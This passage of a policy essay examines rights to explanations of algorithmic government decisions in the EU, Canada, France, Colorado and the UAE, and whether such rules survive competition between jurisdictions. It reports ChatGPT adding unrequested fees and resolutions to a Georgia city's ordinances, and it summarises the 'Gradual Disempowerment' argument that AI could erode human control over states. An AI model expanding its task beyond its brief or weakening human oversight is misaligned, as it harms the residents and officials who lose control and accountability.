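Many systems fall outside Article 86. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which generally excludes software that only applies rules people have written in full. The Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging for that reason. A listed system can also lose its high-risk status if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, though never if it profiles people. Mara's risk score profiles her, so the office couldn't use that exception. It could still argue that choosing whom to investigate isn't the same as deciding who is eligible.

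Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a commentary arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR. That is plausible for fully automated decisions but less convincing for the many cases in which an official signs the decision, since the GDPR right often doesn't cover them.

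It is also uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But shortly before then, with its technical standards running late, the EU postponed the Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment kept the right itself, which the European Commission's *Article 86* includes in the text as of 27 July 2026.

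A claimant refused a benefit this autumn could argue that the right has applied since August and that the agency's system is on the list. The agency could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the high-risk rules start, so the right doesn't yet apply to any system. That reading would make the August date almost meaningless. But the claimant's reading would give people a right against agencies that don't yet have to keep the records needed to honour it. Until a court settles the point, claimants are safer relying on the GDPR or national law.

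### Weaker duties in Canada, Australia and New York

Canada's tiered directive binds federal departments, but it is internal policy rather than an act of parliament. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the resulting score places the system in one of four levels. A system at the second level needs peer review, basic bias tests, quarterly reviews, a way for staff to override it and a way for people to seek redress. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

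The directive also requires departments to explain refusals. This duty becomes stricter as the stakes rise, but the directive doesn't forbid black boxes at any level. Its main weakness is that departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and a department that rates a system's effects as minor has to provide fewer safeguards.

After the Robodebt inquiry, Australia's government consulted the public in 2024 on a general legal framework for automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require federal agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use, and for what kinds of significant decisions. It covers programs that substantially help a person decide, which the GDPR often does not cover. But the change only requires disclosure. The student with the $2,600 Robodebt demand could have read in such a policy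 that the department used tax records to calculate debts, without learning about the averaging.

The list of 86 tools from 19 agencies comes from New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires agencies to report each year on algorithmic tools that materially affect people's rights, benefits or access to services. Agencies must state each tool's purpose, the data it uses and whether a supplier is involved. The law does not give residents a right to the reasons for decisions about them, so they have to rely on due process or the rules of the particular benefit. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but has since rewritten it.

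### How French agencies comply

France's rules are the strictest of these, but agencies follow them poorly. Since 2016 the law has required agencies with more than 50 staff to publish the main rules of the algorithms behind their individual decisions. The Defender of Rights cites observers who call this duty a "dead letter", with a few exceptions. Agencies face no penalty for ignoring it. The duty to mention that an algorithm took part in a decision has the strongest sanction, since a court can cancel a decision that omits this, but it gives people the least information.

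Someone who wants an explanation has to notice the line about the algorithm and write to the agency. Staff may not recognise her letter as a legal request, because people seldom cite the right article of the code. If she has asked for a document and the agency refuses or doesn't reply, she can go to Cada, but its opinions aren't binding, and after that she has to sue.

The Defender of Rights receives few complaints about algorithms, but this is weak evidence that agencies comply. The report explains that people complain about outcomes because they usually can't see the process behind them. Few people with Robodebt debts asked for a review either, so a duty that applies only when someone asks will probably miss most of the people it is meant to help.

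In France, software called Affelnet helps assign pupils to upper secondary schools by adding up points, many of them for school results. In 2021 it rejected every choice a girl had made. Her grades were good, so her surprised parents asked to see the information behind the decision. That information showed 0.000 points for school results. The authority corrected the error, but gave the Defender of Rights no evidence that the committee meant to assist with such decisions had looked at her case. The Defender of Rights suspects that the process handles many other pupils just as automatically.

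A girl with good grades received zero points for them, a mistake anyone could see from the scores. A single overall score of 0.83 would have hidden it, so the case is good evidence for readable scores. It is also evidence against relying on explanations alone, because a simple check for zeros would have caught the error before her family received the rejection.

French universities may use algorithms to rank applicants, but the Constitutional Council has ruled that staff must also assess each application. The volume of applications undermines this requirement. In 2018 one Paris university received 14,777 applications for its law degree and had about a month to rank them. If ten examiners had worked on nothing else for 150 hours each, they would have had about six minutes per application.

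Parliament also exempted universities' ranking methods from parts of the disclosure rules, to protect the confidentiality of examiners' deliberations. Sciences Po Bordeaux has been open about its method, which compares pupils' grades with their class average and favours applicants who have grants or took part in a scheme to widen access. In 2023, pupils from that scheme made up 19% of those found eligible using this method, compared with 3% using the education ministry's standard tool. Other universities may make equally important choices that the exemption makes harder to discover.

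### A readable model and a vague refusal

Canada's immigration department uses a decision tree to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. The system can find an applicant eligible by itself, but only officers refuse applications, and they don't see the system's analysis, so it can't influence them. A scientific review suggested that the department experiment with more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. A rule restricting the department to decisions citizens can follow would have required much the same choice.

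To study how applicants talk about the process, Das and colleagues then collected 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration, about 5% of them in groups specific to visitor visas. One person described a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour stopover. He reported having C$1,500 for the stay, but the reason given in the refusal letter was that his assets were insufficient for the purpose of his travel. Other users tried to work out what officers want, and advised applicants to prove they own property or to get a letter from their employer.

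The posts aren't representative, since people puzzled by a refusal have more reason to write. They also can't show that the decision tree treated anyone badly, because officers wrote the refusals. The study is more useful as evidence that an interpretable model does little for applicants who receive vague letters. A restriction on AI alone would not change these letters. A duty to give specific reasons, whether a person or a machine decided, would do more to help the man with the stopover.

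Sorting also affects how long people wait. Applicants whom the system doesn't fast-track may wait longer, but they receive no decision about this, so no one has to explain it. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". In the posts, applicants describe long waits that affected job offers and family visits. One woman, whose parents had already been refused a visa, wanted them with her when her baby was born.

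### What registers contain and who reads them

The department's published answers to the visa questionnaire show that such documents are useful but limited. From the answers and the scientific review, outsiders could learn that the system was a decision tree and that it never refused anyone. But only nine of the 65 questions about risk ask for a written explanation. The answers give little detail about which facts the model uses or how it sorts applications by complexity, and they mention bias tests and other records that the public can't see.

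Algorithm registers have similar gaps, and many agencies are slow to add records. Central departments in the United Kingdom have to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025.

Most countries don't require governments to disclose the AI systems they use. Of the 135 countries that Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, 18% do, or about 24 countries, while 58% have some framework on AI transparency in general. These figures run to September 2025 and count requirements whether or not agencies follow them. Across all the topics in the index, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a framework was active. If disclosure rules are implemented at no higher a rate, they are having an effect in only about 13 countries.

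There is little good evidence on who reads algorithm registers. The Defender of Rights thinks published material about algorithms remains largely inaccessible to the public even where agencies obey the law, and recommends supporting associations that can interpret it for others. In the visa study, applicants discussed refusals and delays but rarely mentioned how the algorithm worked. Registers are probably most useful to journalists, researchers and advocates.

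One reader who understands an entry can help thousands of people who never see it. This benefit would be greater if each entry gave error rates for different groups, a link to the tests and the name of an official who answers questions. Claimants need different help, such as the entry's address and a short explanation printed on the letters they receive.

### A city manager's 1,974 chatbot sessions

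Formal disclosure rules often miss officials who use a chatbot on their own initiative. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that the journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments in the US, asking for chatbot sessions that had helped to write laws. Some governments refused, many are still searching, and a handful sent screenshots. Only Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, handed over his whole history of 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

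Kingsland has about 20,000 residents, and Spell often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer or a communications officer. In December 2025 he gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules on data centres and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. Within three months the council passed the ordinance 3–0, after one member praised the work and said he didn't know who had done it.

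Guillaud (2026), in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?*, recounts more of Hsieh's findings. Spell asked ChatGPT for an ordinance on the backflow of water into pipes. ChatGPT offered to add a resolution with fees and inspection deadlines, then a guide for staff and customers, and he accepted both. The session took about three minutes, and the city adopted the result almost word for word. When Hsieh asked what some terms in another resolution referred to, Spell suggested asking ChatGPT. Spell says that he and his staff review every ordinance and that AI isn't running the city.

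Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, reports that the council later rescinded the ordinance, which mentioned a zoning district the city doesn't seem to have. The city's water superintendent didn't recognise one of the fees ChatGPT had written and called another a mistake. Spell also reportedly asked ChatGPT to reword an email "without sound like we broke the law", after the city had skipped a public hearing.

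The restriction wouldn't have prevented any of this. A resident can follow how an official applies an ordinance to her. If it sets a $50 fee, she can check that the city charged her $50. But she can't find out why the fee is $50 if nobody in the city chose the figure for a reason. The council could address this by asking whoever submits a draft to justify each number and deadline in it, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. A label saying ChatGPT drafted the text would have been weaker, though it might have prompted someone to ask the water superintendent about the fees before the vote.

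Residents can't count on records requests to reveal how officials use chatbots. In Washington state, requests by two news organisations produced thousands of pages of officials' chatbot sessions, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). In one case, ChatGPT had written all or part of about half the sentences in a mayor's letter supporting a grant application. In Kentucky, Louisville refused a similar request for sessions from its mayor's office, and the state Attorney General upheld the refusal in *25-ORD-365* (2025) under an exemption for notes and preliminary drafts. The city had argued that AI output requires human review. That is a reasonable ground for keeping a rough draft private, but a weak one when a council adopts the draft almost unchanged, as Kingsland's did.

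## Whether the requirement survives competition between cities, states and countries

Kingsland adopted an ordinance that took its city manager about three minutes to produce with ChatGPT. A city that asked for a reason behind every fee would have taken longer. Some people worry that governments which insist on decisions residents can follow will lose out to faster ones. The worry runs like this:

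1. An office that doesn't have to give reasons people can follow can use faster and cheaper systems.
2. Its city can then issue permits sooner and charge lower taxes.
3. Firms and residents who are free to choose move there.
4. Other cities lose jobs and tax revenue.
5. Their councils drop the restriction too, even if most residents everywhere wanted to keep it.

The advantage may be smaller than this suggests, because the restriction still allows software with fixed rules, which can approve a routine building permit in seconds. A city loses much only where a black box would be much faster or better than any system people can follow.

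### Moving to a better town

The economist Charles Tiebout gave an optimistic account of competition between towns in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Towns offer different mixes of taxes and services, and people move to the one they like best. Some people might choose a town that decides quickly and explains little, while others would pay more tax to get reasons they can follow, so both kinds of town could survive.

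Tiebout assumed, among other things, that people can move freely, know what each town offers and don't need a local job. These assumptions don't hold for Mara, who would have to find a deposit and a new flat and couldn't tell in advance how the next town's office would treat her file.

Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice, described a more harmful kind of competition in 1933. States wanted the fees that companies pay to register, so one after another they loosened their company laws. This is the classic example of a race to the bottom, which happens when the people who choose a place aren't the ones harmed by its weak rules. Managers chose where to register, while shareholders and the public had less protection. Some legal scholars reply that investors pay less for shares in badly governed companies, which gives states a reason to keep good laws.

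Strict rules can also spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. US law let California set tighter exhaust limits than other states, carmakers complied because they needed its buyers, and other states later adopted similar limits. Anu Bradford, a law professor, describes a Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide. In her account, the effect requires a large market, a government willing and able to enforce strict rules, customers who can't move away, and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in several.

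Benefit claimants can't easily move away. But a welfare office doesn't sell anything abroad, so its rules can spread only if other governments copy them or its suppliers change their products. If 20 large cities refused to buy software that can't give the true reasons for its decisions, a supplier might build that ability into every copy. It might also sell a cheaper version without it, which is much easier to do with software than with car engines.

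### A game between two cities

Suppose two similar cities each decide whether to keep the restriction. The table shows what one of them gets, depending on what the other does.

| | The other city keeps the rule | The other city drops it |
|---|---|---|
| This city keeps the rule | 3 | 1 |
| This city drops it | 4 | 2 |

A city gets 1 more by dropping the rule whatever the other city does: 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps it, and 2 instead of 1 if the other drops it. So both cities drop it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

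These numbers could mean that the rule is worth 1 to each city, after subtracting for staff time and lost accuracy. If only one city drops the rule, it loses that 1 but gains 2 from business that moves there.

If a city that drops the rule loses c through lawsuits, refunds and lost trust, it gets 4 − c or 2 − c, so keeping the rule is best whenever c is more than 1. With a smaller penalty, such as 0.5, both cities still drop the rule and end up with 1.5 each instead of 2.

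The threshold depends on how much business can move. If that business is worth m instead of 2, keeping the rule is best whenever

c > m − 1

If m is 0.5, both cities keep the rule even without a penalty.

Cities also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each will keep the rule only as long as the other does. A city that drops it gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, because both cities then get 2 instead of 3. If officials value each year at a fraction d of the year before, the later losses add up to

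d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d)

This is at least 1 when d is one half or more, so two patient cities could keep the rule without any penalty. Keeping it would be harder for 200 cities, because the others might not notice when one stops sending proper letters. An official who expects to leave next year also has little reason to be patient.

### Who can leave, and who can sue

The penalty, c, depends on both how likely a city is to get caught and how much it then pays. If only one city in ten ever gets a bill, the bill has to exceed 10 for c to exceed 1.

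Robodebt has cost Australia more than the A$1.7 billion it was meant to save, but an official who thought the government would probably get away with it could still have expected it to save money overall. Some of the compensation won't arrive until 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Michigan's $20 million settlement came to only about $500 for each person the state had falsely accused of fraud, which may not be enough to deter another state.

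A company that wants to build a warehouse can compare several cities, so a city with a slow permit office could lose the project. But the company also has lawyers, and a city that refuses it a permit without a proper reason may soon be in court. A claimant can rarely move to get a fairer office and rarely has a lawyer.

The city could also approve too many permits. If a black box approves the warehouse in an hour, the company won't ask why, but the people living next to the loading bay might, and they can't move as easily as an investor can choose another site. A duty to give reasons for permit decisions should therefore cover neighbours who object as well as rejected applicants.

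Competition for claimants gives a city almost no reason to drop the restriction, but the city may still drop it to save money. A council could spend less on letters and hearings and use the savings to cut taxes for people who can move. A council that cares little about claimants may decide that the restriction isn't worth its cost and drop it even if it has no rivals. Australia's national government introduced Robodebt to save money, although it didn't need to win claimants from anyone.

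### Europe postpones its rules

In July 2026 the EU gave way on dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the AI Omnibus, amends the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that it took only about nine months to become law. These are the main dates for high-risk systems:

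| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The 2030 deadline hasn't changed, but it now covers more systems. For the listed uses, a system used to count as "older" if it was on the market or in use before August 2026. That cutoff is now December 2027.

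Suppose the rent office starts using its tree model on 1 December 2027. It has until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the model's design. If it starts a week later with a new type of model, it has to comply immediately. A supplier could still sell a copy of an older model to another city in 2029, and that city would also get the extra time as long as the design stayed the same. An office that wants to delay compliance therefore has a reason to buy early.

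According to the regulation's preamble, the delay happened because technical standards and national supervisors were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The problem was real, since the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a few countries, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement, and without enforcement the duty would have done little for claimants.

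Critics can answer that governments were excusing their own lateness, since they should have appointed the supervisors by August 2025. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, joined more than 100 other organisations in opposing the Commission's wider package as a rollback of digital rights. The delay gives the companies that build these systems 16 more months to comply, during which claimants go without the protections.

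Under the Omnibus, organisations also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI; they only have to take steps to support their learning. But public offices may now use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check their systems for bias when no other data would do. That should help people who want to judge government by its results, although the regulation doesn't oblige any office to check for bias.

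Competitiveness was clearly part of the case for the Omnibus, but the result was a delay, not a repeal. The Future of Privacy Forum says the Act's core obligations are intact, and the right to an explanation remains. The EU could postpone the rules again in 2027. But the Commission was worried about rivals outside Europe, and no member state could drop the rules by itself to attract business from the others, so the two-city game doesn't describe this case.

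### Colorado keeps the explanations and drops the audits

Colorado had less protection from outside pressure. In 2024 it became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. Governor Jared Polis had doubts from the start, according to the National Law Review, and the state later delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI landscape* reports that industry then criticised the law, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and the state's attorney general said he wouldn't enforce it that summer. President Trump had also issued an executive order against state AI laws.

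In May 2026 the legislature replaced most of the law. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad support from both parties. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It no longer requires companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that it also leaves out the bias audits and a diversity provision that the US Justice Department had challenged.

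Colorado kept the duty to explain when it rewrote its AI law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) describes a shift from impact assessments to notices, explanations after an unfavourable outcome, a right to correct data and meaningful human review. The new law also covers some federally regulated companies that the old one exempted, so it isn't weaker in every way.

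People who judge decisions by their results would say Colorado should have kept the requirement to assess high-risk systems rather than the requirement to explain decisions, because explanations to individuals don't reveal bias against a group. Colorado may have chosen explanations partly because they cost less. A company has to explain only its unfavourable decisions, while it would have had to assess every high-risk system whether or not anyone complained.

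If so, competition might threaten audits more than it threatens explanations. But one state is weak evidence, and federal hostility to the discrimination rules explains Colorado's choice at least as well. Baker McKenzie's *Colorado legislature approves comprehensive rewrite of state AI law* describes the rewrite as part of a global trend towards lighter AI rules. That trend could reflect competition, lobbying or second thoughts about laws that governments passed quickly.

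Federal pressure also works differently from competition between states. Under competition, Colorado would relax its rules because firms might leave for Texas. A federal law that overrode state rules would end them in every state at once, even if no firm had threatened to leave.

### Rules for companies and rules for government offices

We can learn little from either case about a rule that limits only what government may do. The AI Act covers public authorities, but many of its costs fall on the companies that build the systems. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (2026) lists essential government services among the decisions the new law covers, yet the National Law Review describes the law as one about companies' use of AI.

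A company that dislikes a rule on its own products can move or stop selling them where the rule applies. A rule that makes the local welfare office explain its decisions gives the company much less reason to leave. The restriction would affect the company only through taxes and its own dealings with the city, such as permits.

Trump's order of December 2025 told officials to propose a federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt rules on how state governments buy and use AI. A state that restricted only its own agencies would therefore probably meet less federal resistance than Colorado did.

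Suppliers may lobby against rules on government, and so may agencies that find them expensive. France has kept its limits on automated administrative decisions since 2018, but this is weak evidence that such rules can last. French agencies ignore many of their duties to publish and explain, and they have no reason to seek repeal of a rule they can ignore. Enforcement would show more clearly whether the limits can survive opposition.

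### Governments that advertise AI

Some governments now present AI-run administration as a reason to live or invest in their territory. Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, wants to be the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. In *Abu Dhabi to be the world’s first fully AI-native government*, the emirate's Department of Government Enablement promises to spend 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion), automate 100% of processes and introduce more than 200 AI tools. It expects the plan to add more than 24 billion dirhams to the economy.

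The department's digital chief, Wesam Lootah, told Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*, that more than 100 uses of AI were live in October 2026, about half the number in the plan, and more than 200 others were in development. The government's app, TAMM, handles over 17 million transactions a year and completes 96% of them "autonomously". That percentage is a poor measure of how many decisions AI makes, because an ordinary website can also take payment for a parking fine without an official.

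AutoGov, the best-known feature of Abu Dhabi's app, renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments. Rashid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, reports that it is optional. A resident can authorise the app to renew her car registration automatically from then on. Few people want reasons for a renewal, and a fixed rule could handle most renewals, so the restriction would allow much of what Abu Dhabi advertises.

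TAMM also gives residents one useful check that doesn't depend on an explanation. *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a resident can photograph a broken streetlight, and the department responsible can't close the request until she confirms the repair. Health data is a harder case. Rashid found that hospitals and clinics can share medical records without written consent, and that it isn't clear whether patients can refuse AI analysis of their records while still letting doctors use them.

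In April 2026 the UAE's federal government announced a more ambitious plan to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. A minister who delays a system to check whether it can explain its refusals could therefore receive a lower rating.

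Officials have promised much less about reasons than about speed:

- The federal plan includes "clear governance frameworks", according to the UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services*.
- Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary-general of the UAE cabinet, said in January that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", as the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) records. The plan for autonomous decision-making came three months later.
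- Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement promises to preserve human oversight and accountability.
- Dubai's AI policy for government bodies names explainability as a principle, according to OGN News (2025).

None of these statements gives a resident the right to know why an agent refused her application. Dubai's principle is as ambiguous as Barcelona's, since an office could satisfy it by attaching an explanation to a black box. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) classes the federal plan as a hazard, which means harm is plausible but nobody has reported any.

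Abu Dhabi is also offering its government services platform to other governments, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026). Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reports on a partnership meant to reduce waits from days to minutes. If many governments buy the platform, they may also adopt Abu Dhabi's choices about what to tell residents, much as carmakers spread California's exhaust limits.

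Experts interviewed in *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) think the speed and predictability of a government that uses agentic AI could become an economic advantage. They may be right about speed, but predictability is a reason to use rules people can follow, because an investor needs to know what a permit depends on before she buys the land.

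Stanciuc argues that only an absolute monarchy could rebuild the state this way, and that no democracy could copy it. That seems too strong, since Estonia, a democracy, is also building AI agents into its public services. The political system probably makes more difference to what residents can do when the software treats them badly. Abu Dhabi's residents can't vote out the government, and most are foreigners whose right to stay may depend on a job.

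In a survey that Rashid cites, 86% of people in the UAE trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 53% across 28 other countries. UAE law punishes insults to the country's rulers, so it is hard to know how freely people answered. Even if the figure is accurate, it reflects years of quick renewals and completed projects more than experience of being wrongly refused by an AI agent.

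### Keeping the vote but losing control

Citizens could also lose influence over their own government without any firm or resident moving away. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen slowly, as AI takes over more work, without any AI seizing power. Applied to states, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People influence the state directly, by voting, and indirectly, because it depends on their work and taxes.
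2. AI replaces much of this work, and the state raises more of its money from AI companies' profits.
3. The state then has less reason to make sure that citizens are represented.
4. Institutions that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't, so it is hard for anyone to hold back.
5. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

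They think the loss could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

Even a much milder version would matter for public administration. Suppose AI agents adjust the rent rules every week and no official reads the changes. Mara can still vote against the minister, but if nobody can tell which of 50 changes cut Mara's support, the next minister won't know what to reverse. There would also be fewer caseworkers to notice that something was wrong, refuse to go along with it or talk to a journalist.

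Oil-funded states offer a rough test of the second and third steps, because they too can fund themselves without taxing many people. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to make countries less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and didn't find this effect. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and is still one. So the danger may be smaller where strong institutions come first, though oil never replaced officials and judges as AI might.

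The treatment of pensioners is another reason for doubt. Most no longer work, and many pay little tax, yet governments are usually careful not to anger them, because they vote. This suggests that voting can protect people whose work the state doesn't need. But pensioners know when their pensions have gone down and whom to blame, while citizens might not know when a government run by agents has made them worse off, or who is responsible.

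The fourth step is also less convincing for cities than for companies. A company that falls too far behind its rivals goes bankrupt, but a city that takes two weeks longer over permits will still exist and have a council, even if it grows more slowly.

People could also use AI to keep up. A claimants' group could have its own model read all 50 changes and report the ones that affect rent support, much as Caputo suggests AI might explain the government. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close supervision of AI workers will be enough, because they expect the work to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. That may be true of the economy as a whole, but a government can choose to change its rent rules twice a year instead of every week.

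The restriction would help with this narrower problem, because agents could decide cases only under rules that people can follow. The restriction wouldn't make the state depend on its citizens again if the state no longer needed their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing that.

### What could hold the rule in place

The most direct remedy in the two-city game is a national minimum rule. If neither city may drop the restriction, both get 3. The minimum should let cities set stricter rules, unlike a federal law that overrides local ones. It also has to cover national agencies, because Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal involved national schemes. It can't bind other countries, but this matters little for benefits, because Mara can't apply for her rent support in Abu Dhabi.

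A national rule is only as stable as the majority behind it, as the new dates in the AI Act show. Governments can also raise the cost of breaking the rule. Suppose an agency saves 40 each time it sends a vague letter instead of a proper one, and one vague letter in 50 leads to a payout. The payout has to exceed 2,000 to outweigh the saving. If more frequent checks caught one vague letter in ten, a payout above 400 would be enough. The money should come out of the agency's own budget within a year or so, while the officials who chose to save the 40 are still there.

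Cities can make the rule cheaper to keep by buying software together. If a supplier charges 600,000 to make a benefits system show the true reasons for its decisions, a small town can't afford it, but 12 towns would pay 50,000 each. San José in California started a coalition in 2023 whose member agencies share contract terms and a standard fact sheet for suppliers to fill in. Joint buying also makes the group a customer that a supplier doesn't want to lose. But cities can leave for a cheaper offer, and the group may accept weak terms to keep everyone in. Joint buying also doesn't affect systems that governments build themselves, as French authorities often do.

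Constitutional protection is the hardest to bargain away. A council that wants to attract investors can't repeal the hearing that *Goldberg* guarantees to US welfare recipients, and the French parliament can't override the Constitutional Council with an ordinary law. But mistakes in a constitution are also hard to correct. If a constitution banned black boxes from all public decisions, a hospital might have to give up the kidney-matching system that 33 of 36 jurors preferred, and changing the ban could take years.

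A constitution is therefore a better place for a right to be told the true reasons for a decision, and to have a fresh hearing, before someone loses a home, an income or their liberty. Legislatures can decide which models agencies may use and revise that list as the technology changes.
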